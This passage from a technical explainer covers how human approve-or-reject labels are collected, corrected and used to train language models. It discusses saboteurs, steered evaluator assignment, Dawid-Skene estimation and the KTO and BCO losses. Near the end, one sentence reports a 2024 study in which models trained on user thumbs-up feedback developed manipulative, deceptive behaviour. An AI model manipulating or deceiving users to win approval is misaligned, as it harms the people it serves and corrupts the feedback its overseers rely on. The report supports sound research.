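These figures may exaggerate the danger, because the simulated saboteurs always knew which notes were helpful. Even in the baseline simulation, without saboteurs, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes. Sabotage may do less harm to labels for training an AI model. If 20% of evaluators always rejected good outputs and the rest always approved them, a majority vote of three would still approve about 90% of those outputs. Community Notes sets a higher standard for publication, which gives more power to people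 who object.

Removing evaluators who often disagree with the majority works against a few saboteurs, but can fail once there are enough of them to change the majority judgement. Known-answer questions don't have this weakness, though they can't cover contested topics. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side. A requester could similarly look for sudden changes in the approval rate for one topic, then check whether the outputs had changed.

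### Steering honest labels by choosing who gives them

Whoever assigns the work can steer a model even if every evaluator is sincere. Suppose one evaluator rejects 80% of answers about health and 20% of those about politics, and a second evaluator does the reverse. There is one answer on each topic, and each evaluator will label one of them. If the organiser gives each evaluator the topic they are strict about, the two answers together receive 1.6 rejections on average. If the organiser swaps the tasks, they receive 0.4. Both evaluators do the same amount of work and label honestly either way.

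In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) name this practice after the manipulation of electoral districts. In their model, the organiser can't change how many outputs each person judges, how many people judge each output or, in some cases, the demographic mix of each panel. The organiser uses people's past labels to predict how they will judge new outputs, then assigns the work to get as many or as few "unsafe" labels as possible.

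Such an organiser can exploit only differences in what evaluators object to, which account for much of their disagreement. Differences in general strictness don't help, because each evaluator's workload is fixed, so one who rejects more of everything adds the same expected number of rejections wherever they work.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the DICES chatbot conversations. They selected a few of the recorded safety labels, as if each person had judged only a few conversations, and trained a small language model on those labels to flag unsafe conversations. The table compares assignments designed to increase "unsafe" labels with the average of six assignments that ignored past labels.

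| Data | Labels used for training | Change in share of new conversations flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split | 312 | +63 points | 48 to 77 |
| 104 people, second split | 312 | +5 points | 0.05 to 13 |
| 144 people, 3 labels each | 432 | +9 points | 5 to 13 |
| 144 people, 9 labels each | 1,296 | +6 points | −3 to 14 |

Someone starting from an ordinary assignment would have had to reverse about 94 of the 312 labels to create the same training data. A different language model showed the same contrast between the two splits, with increases of 37 and 2 points.

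The other results are less certain. The interval for the second split barely excludes zero, and whether the effect is statistically significant depends on how it is calculated. The interval for the largest dataset includes zero. Liu and colleagues' first estimate for that dataset, which used only two ordinary assignments for comparison, was −6 points. The estimate later changed to +6, almost entirely because they used different ordinary assignments. Models trained on those ordinary assignments disagreed on 13% of conversations on average. Chance differences in who judges what can therefore also affect the model, even when nobody is trying to steer it.

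In a second set of experiments, which used 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos, the organiser could push the model's scores up or down. Models pushed in opposite directions differed by an average of 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept each person's past ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to. To steer the model, the organiser needs to know what each person is strict about, so hiding individual labelling histories from whoever assigns the work should help prevent it.

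Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy on the videos. A rule that ignores everyone's judgements fixes half of the assignments in advance, and the organiser fills the remaining places. This leaves the organiser fewer tasks to swap, and the swaps must still fit everyone's remaining workload. The remedy cut the gap between the two models from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a different image model, without reducing the number of ratings. They did not test it on the DICES conversations. A second remedy, which they tested on both kinds of data, fixed how many items of each type of content a person judged. It narrowed the gap for videos but gave no clear benefit for conversations.

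A requester with no reason to choose particular evaluators could assign all the work at random. It should commit to the draw beforehand, because otherwise the organiser could repeat it until a convenient assignment came up. But requesters often have good reasons to choose. Sending the ibuprofen answer to a pharmacist makes a rejection more likely, and few people would call that manipulation. Counting how many labels each person gave can't distinguish a choice like this from manipulation, so an auditor would also need to know the assignment rule and what information the organiser had when applying it.

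## Recovering quality from noisy labels and training on them

After collecting the labels, a requester can use statistics to correct some mistakes and to adjust for some evaluators being stricter than others. Most of these methods rely on disagreement between evaluators, so they work best when evaluators make different mistakes.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose each evaluator approves 95% of acceptable outputs and 40% of unacceptable ones. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three approves 99% of acceptable outputs and 35% of unacceptable ones. A majority of nine approves 27% of unacceptable outputs.

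But the 40% may be an average over very different faults. Suppose half of the unacceptable outputs state a wrong dose, which evaluators approve 10% of the time, and half omit a warning, which they approve 70% of the time. More votes then make the result worse:

| Evaluators voting | Unacceptable outputs approved if all faults are equally hard to see | Unacceptable outputs approved if half are wrong doses and half are omissions |
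|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 41% |
| 9 | 27% | 45% |

Voting makes the more common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Nine evaluators voting together catch nearly every wrong dose but approve 90% of the omissions. A requester who measured only the average error rate could not tell which column applied.

The requester could have three evaluators judge each output and approve it only if all three do. With the mixed faults, this lets through 17% of the unacceptable outputs instead of 41%, but rejects 14% of the acceptable ones.

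### Estimating each evaluator's error rates

A majority vote counts everyone equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate, without using known answers. It assumes that every output has a hidden true label and that every evaluator has two fixed error rates, one for false approvals and one for false rejections. The method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate each evaluator's error rates. It then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to work out the likely true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

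Suppose evaluators A, B and C label the same 30 outputs, and we take the majority vote as the first guess.

| Number of outputs | A | B | C | Majority | Chance that the output is unacceptable, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | 1% |
| 1 | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve | 61% |
| 1 | Approve | Reject | Approve | Approve | 21% |
| 1 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Approve | 21% |
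| 4 | Reject | Reject | Approve | Reject | 98% |
| 4 | Reject | Approve | Reject | Reject | 98% |
| 1 | Approve | Reject | Reject | Reject | 88% |
| 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 99.9% |

By majority vote, 20 outputs are acceptable and 10 are not. Each evaluator rejected one of the 20, which is a false rejection rate of 5%. Of the 10 unacceptable outputs, A approved one and B and C approved four each, so their false approval rates are 10%, 40% and 40%.

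Now take the output that only A rejected. We multiply the share of each kind of output by the chance that it would receive these three labels:

acceptable: 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.030

unacceptable: 1/3 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.048

The chance that it is unacceptable is 0.048 / (0.030 + 0.048), or 61%. A's rejection outweighs two approvals because A rarely rejects good outputs, while B and C often approve bad ones. The other single rejections don't change the verdict, because A approved those outputs.

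The next round recounts errors using these chances instead of the majority vote. A's false rejection rate falls to 2.9%, the false approval rates of B and C rise to 45%, and the estimated chance that the disputed output is unacceptable becomes 79%. All of these estimates are rough because they come from only 30 outputs.

The method needs at least three evaluators per output unless the requester has other information. Two evaluators can produce four combinations of labels, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the four error rates and the share of acceptable outputs. With three evaluators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. The labels fit equally well if we swap "acceptable" and "unacceptable" throughout and reverse everyone's error rates, so the requester must also assume that most evaluators are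 better than chance. Known-answer questions help with both problems, because the requester can fix the true labels for those questions from the start.

The method also assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently of each other among acceptable outputs, and likewise among unacceptable ones. When this is false, it can rate the best evaluator as worse than the others. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are acceptable, 20 state a wrong dose and 10 omit a warning. Evaluator A labels all of them correctly, while B and C reject every wrong dose but approve every output that omits a warning. The method will estimate that 80 outputs are acceptable, that B and C make no mistakes, and that A wrongly rejects 12.5% of acceptable outputs. Under the independence assumption, these estimates fit the labels better than the true values do, because B and C would rarely miss the same 10 outputs if each independently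 missed a third of the 30 unacceptable ones.

### Giving each evaluator a personal bar

An alternative model separates the quality of the outputs from the strictness of the evaluators. It gives each output a faultiness, q, and each evaluator a cut-off, k, on the same scale:

P(evaluator i rejects output j) = Φ(q_j − k_i)

This is the same cut-off as in signal detection theory, but the requester estimates every q and k together from the labels, without knowing which outputs are acceptable.

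Suppose a lenient evaluator rejects 16% of model X's outputs and a strict one rejects 31% of model Y's. The requester then asks the strict evaluator to label a sample of X's outputs too, and they reject 50%. On the bell-curve scale, rejection rates of 16%, 31% and 50% correspond to −1, −0.5 and 0. The lenient evaluator is one unit below the strict one on X's outputs, so they should also be one unit below the strict evaluator's −0.5 on Y's. That puts them at about −1.5, a rejection rate of 7%. Y is therefore better than X, even though its original rejection rate was higher. This simple version assumes that both models' outputs vary equally in quality and that both evaluators are equally consistent.

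The comparison depends on both evaluators having labelled some of the same outputs. If nobody had labelled outputs from both models, the difference could come from either the models or the evaluators. Not every pair of evaluators has to share outputs, since A can be compared with C through B, but some chain of shared outputs must connect them.

The model also needs a fixed reference point, because adding 1 to every q and every k leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The requester can set the average cut-off to zero to compare outputs with each other, but to tell which ones meet its standard, it needs some outputs whose position relative to the requested bar it already knows. To compare outputs labelled in different months, it should include some of the earlier outputs in the later batch, so that drift in the evaluators' bars isn't mistaken for a change in quality.

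A single bar per person can't represent someone who is strict about health and lenient about politics. The requester could estimate a separate bar for each topic, but that would require overlapping labels within each topic.

### Correcting an approval rate

Sometimes the requester only needs to know what share of outputs is acceptable. If T is the share of acceptable outputs that evaluators approve and F is the share of unacceptable ones they approve, then

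approval rate = share acceptable × T + (1 − share acceptable) × F

Rearranging gives

share acceptable = (approval rate − F) / (T − F)

If evaluators approve 95% of acceptable outputs, 40% of unacceptable ones and 85% of all outputs, the share of outputs that are acceptable is (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 82%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

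The correction doesn't identify which outputs are unacceptable. In this example, about 9% of the approved outputs are unacceptable and 27% of the rejected ones are acceptable.

The estimate's accuracy depends on T and F, which the requester usually has to measure on known-answer questions. If the requester measured F on 50 unacceptable outputs, its 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, and the estimated share of acceptable outputs could be from 76% to 86%. Easy test questions are a bigger problem because adding more of them doesn't correct the error. If evaluators approve 40% of unacceptable test outputs but 70% of unacceptable real ones, whose faults are subtler, the true share of acceptable outputs is 60%. With approval rates of 80% for acceptable outputs and 40% for unacceptable ones, the formula gives 112%, an impossible result that shows the requester something is wrong.

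The rates can also change as the model improves, because training on approvals removes the visible faults first. Suppose the next version gets 90% approval. With the old rates, the formula gives 91% acceptable, up from 82%. But if evaluators now approve 70% of the unacceptable outputs that remain, the real figure is 80%, slightly worse than before. So the requester has to measure F again on faults from the new model.

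### Training on single labels

The best-known way to train a language model on pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. KTO and binary classifier optimization (BCO) adapt the idea to single outputs that users or evaluators have approved or rejected. All three give an output a score

s = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

The score is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the original. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a pair in which the evaluator preferred an output with score w to one with score l, DPO's loss is −log σ(w − l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) rises from 0 to 1 as u increases.

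A single label has no second output for comparison, so KTO and BCO compare the score with a reference point, z:

| | Loss for an approved output | Loss for a rejected output | Reference point z |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | λ_A × [1 − σ(s − z)] | λ_R × [1 − σ(z − s)] | Average score of outputs matched with the wrong prompts, or 0 if that is negative |
| BCO | −log σ(s − z) | −log σ(z − s) | Halfway between the average score of approved outputs and that of rejected ones |

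Both losses push approved outputs above the reference point z and rejected outputs below it. KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the model makes approved outputs more likely only by crudely shifting everything it writes, z rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved outputs. When they removed z, the score on a school mathematics test dropped by 4 points.

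Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived BCO's reference point from DPO. Take one approved output with score w and one rejected output with score l. BCO's two losses add up to the logarithm of

(1 + e^−(w − z)) × (1 + e^(l − z)) = 1 + e^−(w − l) + e^−(w − z) + e^(l − z)

DPO's loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right, so BCO's loss is always larger, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. The last two terms account for the gap between the two losses. Their product doesn't depend on z, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when z is halfway between w and l.

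Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO's rule that z can't be negative. They argue that a floor of zero holds the model back, because average scores on the training outputs have to fall as the model moves away from the original. On a dataset of helpfulness scores, they counted a score of 4 as approval and 3 or less as rejection. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat both KTO and DPO for all four models they trained. On two datasets of pairs, BCO did about as well as DPO, and KTO usually did worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found KTO as good as DPO or better in their experiments, so the ranking seems to depend on the model and the data.

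### Surprising labels and divided opinions

BCO gives the most weight to labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, while KTO gives them almost none. Suppose someone approves an output whose score is 3 below the reference point. The output's influence on the next training step is proportional to σ(3), or 0.95, under BCO, but to σ(3) × σ(−3), or 0.05, under KTO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a possible advantage, since a surprising label may well be a mistake. They also acknowledge that KTO may ignore difficult but important examples. The ibuprofen answer shows how this could happen. If most evaluators approve fluent answers without warnings, those answers will get high scores, and a pharmacist's rejection of one will be the surprising label. KTO would then give little weight to the only correct label, while the mistaken approvals would look normal.

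The two losses also treat disagreement differently. Suppose a share p of evaluators approves a certain kind of output, and hold z fixed. If every label counts equally, BCO's loss is lowest when σ(s − z) = p. For a joke that 70% approve, training should stop when the score is about 0.85 above z, so the size of the change still reflects the minority's objection. KTO's average loss is lowest at one extreme or the other. It keeps raising the score if

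p > λ_R / (λ_A + λ_R)

With equal weights, KTO therefore resolves contradictions in favour of the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues note this and add that many theories of fairness would object. The formula is the same as the one for two-price payments, with the training weights in place of the prices. A developer who wants the model to write only what at least 90% of evaluators would approve can set λ_R to nine times λ_A.

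### When approvals greatly outnumber rejections

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that approvals carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of rejections. With 900 approvals and 100 rejections, each rejection then counts six to nine times as much as an approval. By the formula above, an output then needs an approval rate of 86% to 90%, up from 50%. A developer who uses these weights only to compensate for uneven numbers therefore also makes the model more cautious. That may be right for medical advice, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest even heavier weights on rejections for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

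Having few rejections seems to do less harm than having few approvals. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) split pairs of answers into single labels and discarded 99% of either the approvals or the rejections. KTO's win rate was 48% with few rejections but only 23% with few approvals, when the model often produced repetitive or meaningless text. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier discarded up to 90% of approvals and, with adjusted weights, still beat DPO. A good overall win rate with few rejections doesn't show that the model learned to avoid rare faults, such as a missing warning, because the remaining rejections may not include any examples of them.

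Imbalance can also shift BCO's reference point, z. Jung and colleagues' formula averages the scores of approved and rejected outputs separately. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the standard method as averaging all the scores in a batch together, which lets z drift towards the larger group. Suppose 95 approved outputs have an average score of 1 and five rejected outputs have an average of −1. Separate averaging puts z at 0, halfway between the groups, while joint averaging puts it at 0.9. A rejected output with a score of −1 is then further below z, so its influence on training falls by about half, from 0.27 to 0.13, even though rejections are already scarce. Ma and colleagues keep separate running averages for the two groups, which made their own method much less sensitive to imbalance.

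### When strictness varies by topic

If evaluators are strict about health and lenient about small talk, most rejections will concern health and most approvals will concern small talk. The training data then contain little information about which health answers are better, and the many rejections push the model away from good health answers as well as bad ones.

Jung and colleagues tested a correction for this kind of mismatch. They trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether evaluators would approve the output, then multiplied the weight of each rejection by the predicted odds of approval for its prompt. Suppose evaluators approve 20 of 100 health answers and 80 of 100 small-talk replies. Each health rejection gets a weight of 0.25, so the 80 rejections count as 20, the same as the approvals. Each small-talk rejection gets a weight of 4, so the 20 rejections count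 as 80. This balances approvals and rejections within each topic, but it also makes one mistaken rejection of a small-talk reply count as much as 16 rejections of health answers.

In one test with a small model, this correction and the halfway reference point together raised the win rate against GPT-3.5's answers from 12.2% to 16.2%. Either change alone helped less. The differences in approval came from AI-assigned helpfulness scores for different types of task, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works when people have different standards for approval.

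### Training with wrong labels

Most research on training with wrong labels is about pairwise comparisons. *PORT* (2026) describes three approaches: softening the loss so that no single label counts too much, removing suspicious pairs, and giving doubtful pairs less weight. *PLC-DPO* (2026) proposes correcting the labels, by reversing some and treating others as expressing no preference. Removing suspicious labels is risky when evaluators share a blind spot. For example, a filter that uses a reward model that gives high scores to answers missing necessary warnings will remove the labels of the people who noticed the omissions.

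The evidence on how KTO copes with noisy labels is mixed. In *SeaPO* (2025), noisy data affected DPO more than KTO. The rejected answer in a pair was sometimes correct too. After training on this original data, DPO's results were slightly unstable, while KTO's improved modestly. When the researchers inserted errors into the rejected answers, which made the contrast clearer, DPO's score rose by almost 4 points.

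Ma and colleagues tested KTO and BCO on a different task, imitating a particular user's writing. They treated the user's own texts as approved and other people's texts as rejected, although many of the rejected texts would have suited the user too. On all five writing tasks, both methods matched the words of the user's real texts less well than ordinary training on the user's texts alone. BCO did slightly better than KTO each time, so KTO's tendency to ignore surprising labels gave it no advantage here.

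To correct for the acceptable texts among the rejections, Ma and colleagues estimate their share, α, and replace the average loss on rejected texts with

(average loss on rejected texts − α × average loss if approved texts had been rejected) / (1 − α)

This subtraction works like the one in the approval-rate formula. It outperformed KTO, BCO and ordinary training on all five tasks. In the earlier example, where 27% of rejected outputs were acceptable, a developer could set α to 0.27. But the subtraction assumes that wrongly rejected outputs resemble approved ones. If evaluators reject good answers mostly because the answers contain long warnings, too few approved outputs will contain such warnings to cancel the error.

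None of these experiments compares KTO with BCO after reversing a known share of approve-or-reject labels, so it is unclear which handles random mistakes better. Neither method can correct a bias in what users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained repeatedly with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels developed manipulative behaviour, which the paper attributes to the imperfect feedback, not to KTO.

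### Inferring which users pay attention

A developer can't easily give known-answer questions to ordinary users, because they choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose another test, for chatbots that sometimes show two replies and ask which is better. The developer secretly takes one reply from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while users who click at random will choose it half the time:

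P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.8, someone who chooses the stronger model 74% of the time has an η of 0.8. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness by alternating between two calculations, as in Dawid and Skene's method, and then train only on the more attentive users' choices.

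We can't estimate both μ and a person's attentiveness from their choices alone. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly careless if μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it by having experts label a few dozen pairs.

The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Training on the top 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main comparisons. With a μ of 0.74, the win rate rose from 60% to 64%, compared with 67% when they used each user's true attentiveness. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

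The method could more easily go wrong with real users. If the stronger model writes longer replies, someone who always picks the longer one will seem attentive, while someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's brevity will seem careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, and mention letting attentiveness vary from one reply to the next.

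A developer could try something similar with single labels by comparing how often a user approves replies from each model. Suppose 90% of the stronger model's replies and 60% of the weaker one's are acceptable. A user who approves 95% of acceptable replies and 40% of unacceptable ones will approve 90% of the stronger model's replies and 73% of the weaker one's. With 50 labels for each model, the difference between those approval rates is only about twice its standard error. Users of the programming assistant described earlier rated about 0.6% of turns, so an average user would need nearly 17,000 turns to supply those 100 labels.

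### Mistakes that every evaluator makes

In the earlier example of 100 medical answers, A might, like B and C, never have heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and blood thinners. All three would then approve the 70 acceptable answers and the 10 with omissions, and reject the 20 with wrong doses. They would give the same labels if 80 answers were acceptable, 20 had wrong doses and none had omissions.

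Any method that uses only the labels therefore gives the same result in both cases and is wrong in at least one. This applies to majority votes, estimated error rates, personal bars and every training loss, however many evaluators the requester hires. Adding the text of the outputs doesn't help by itself, because a program can detect that some answers lack a warning but can't infer from unanimous approvals that the warning was necessary.

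The requester needs information from outside the group, such as a pharmacist's judgement, a drug database or records of what happened to patients, but may not need much of it. In this example, 10 of the 80 approved answers omit a necessary warning, so a pharmacist who checks 20 of the 80 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty answer. In a much larger batch where only one approved answer in 100 had the fault, the pharmacist would have to check about 300 for the same chance.
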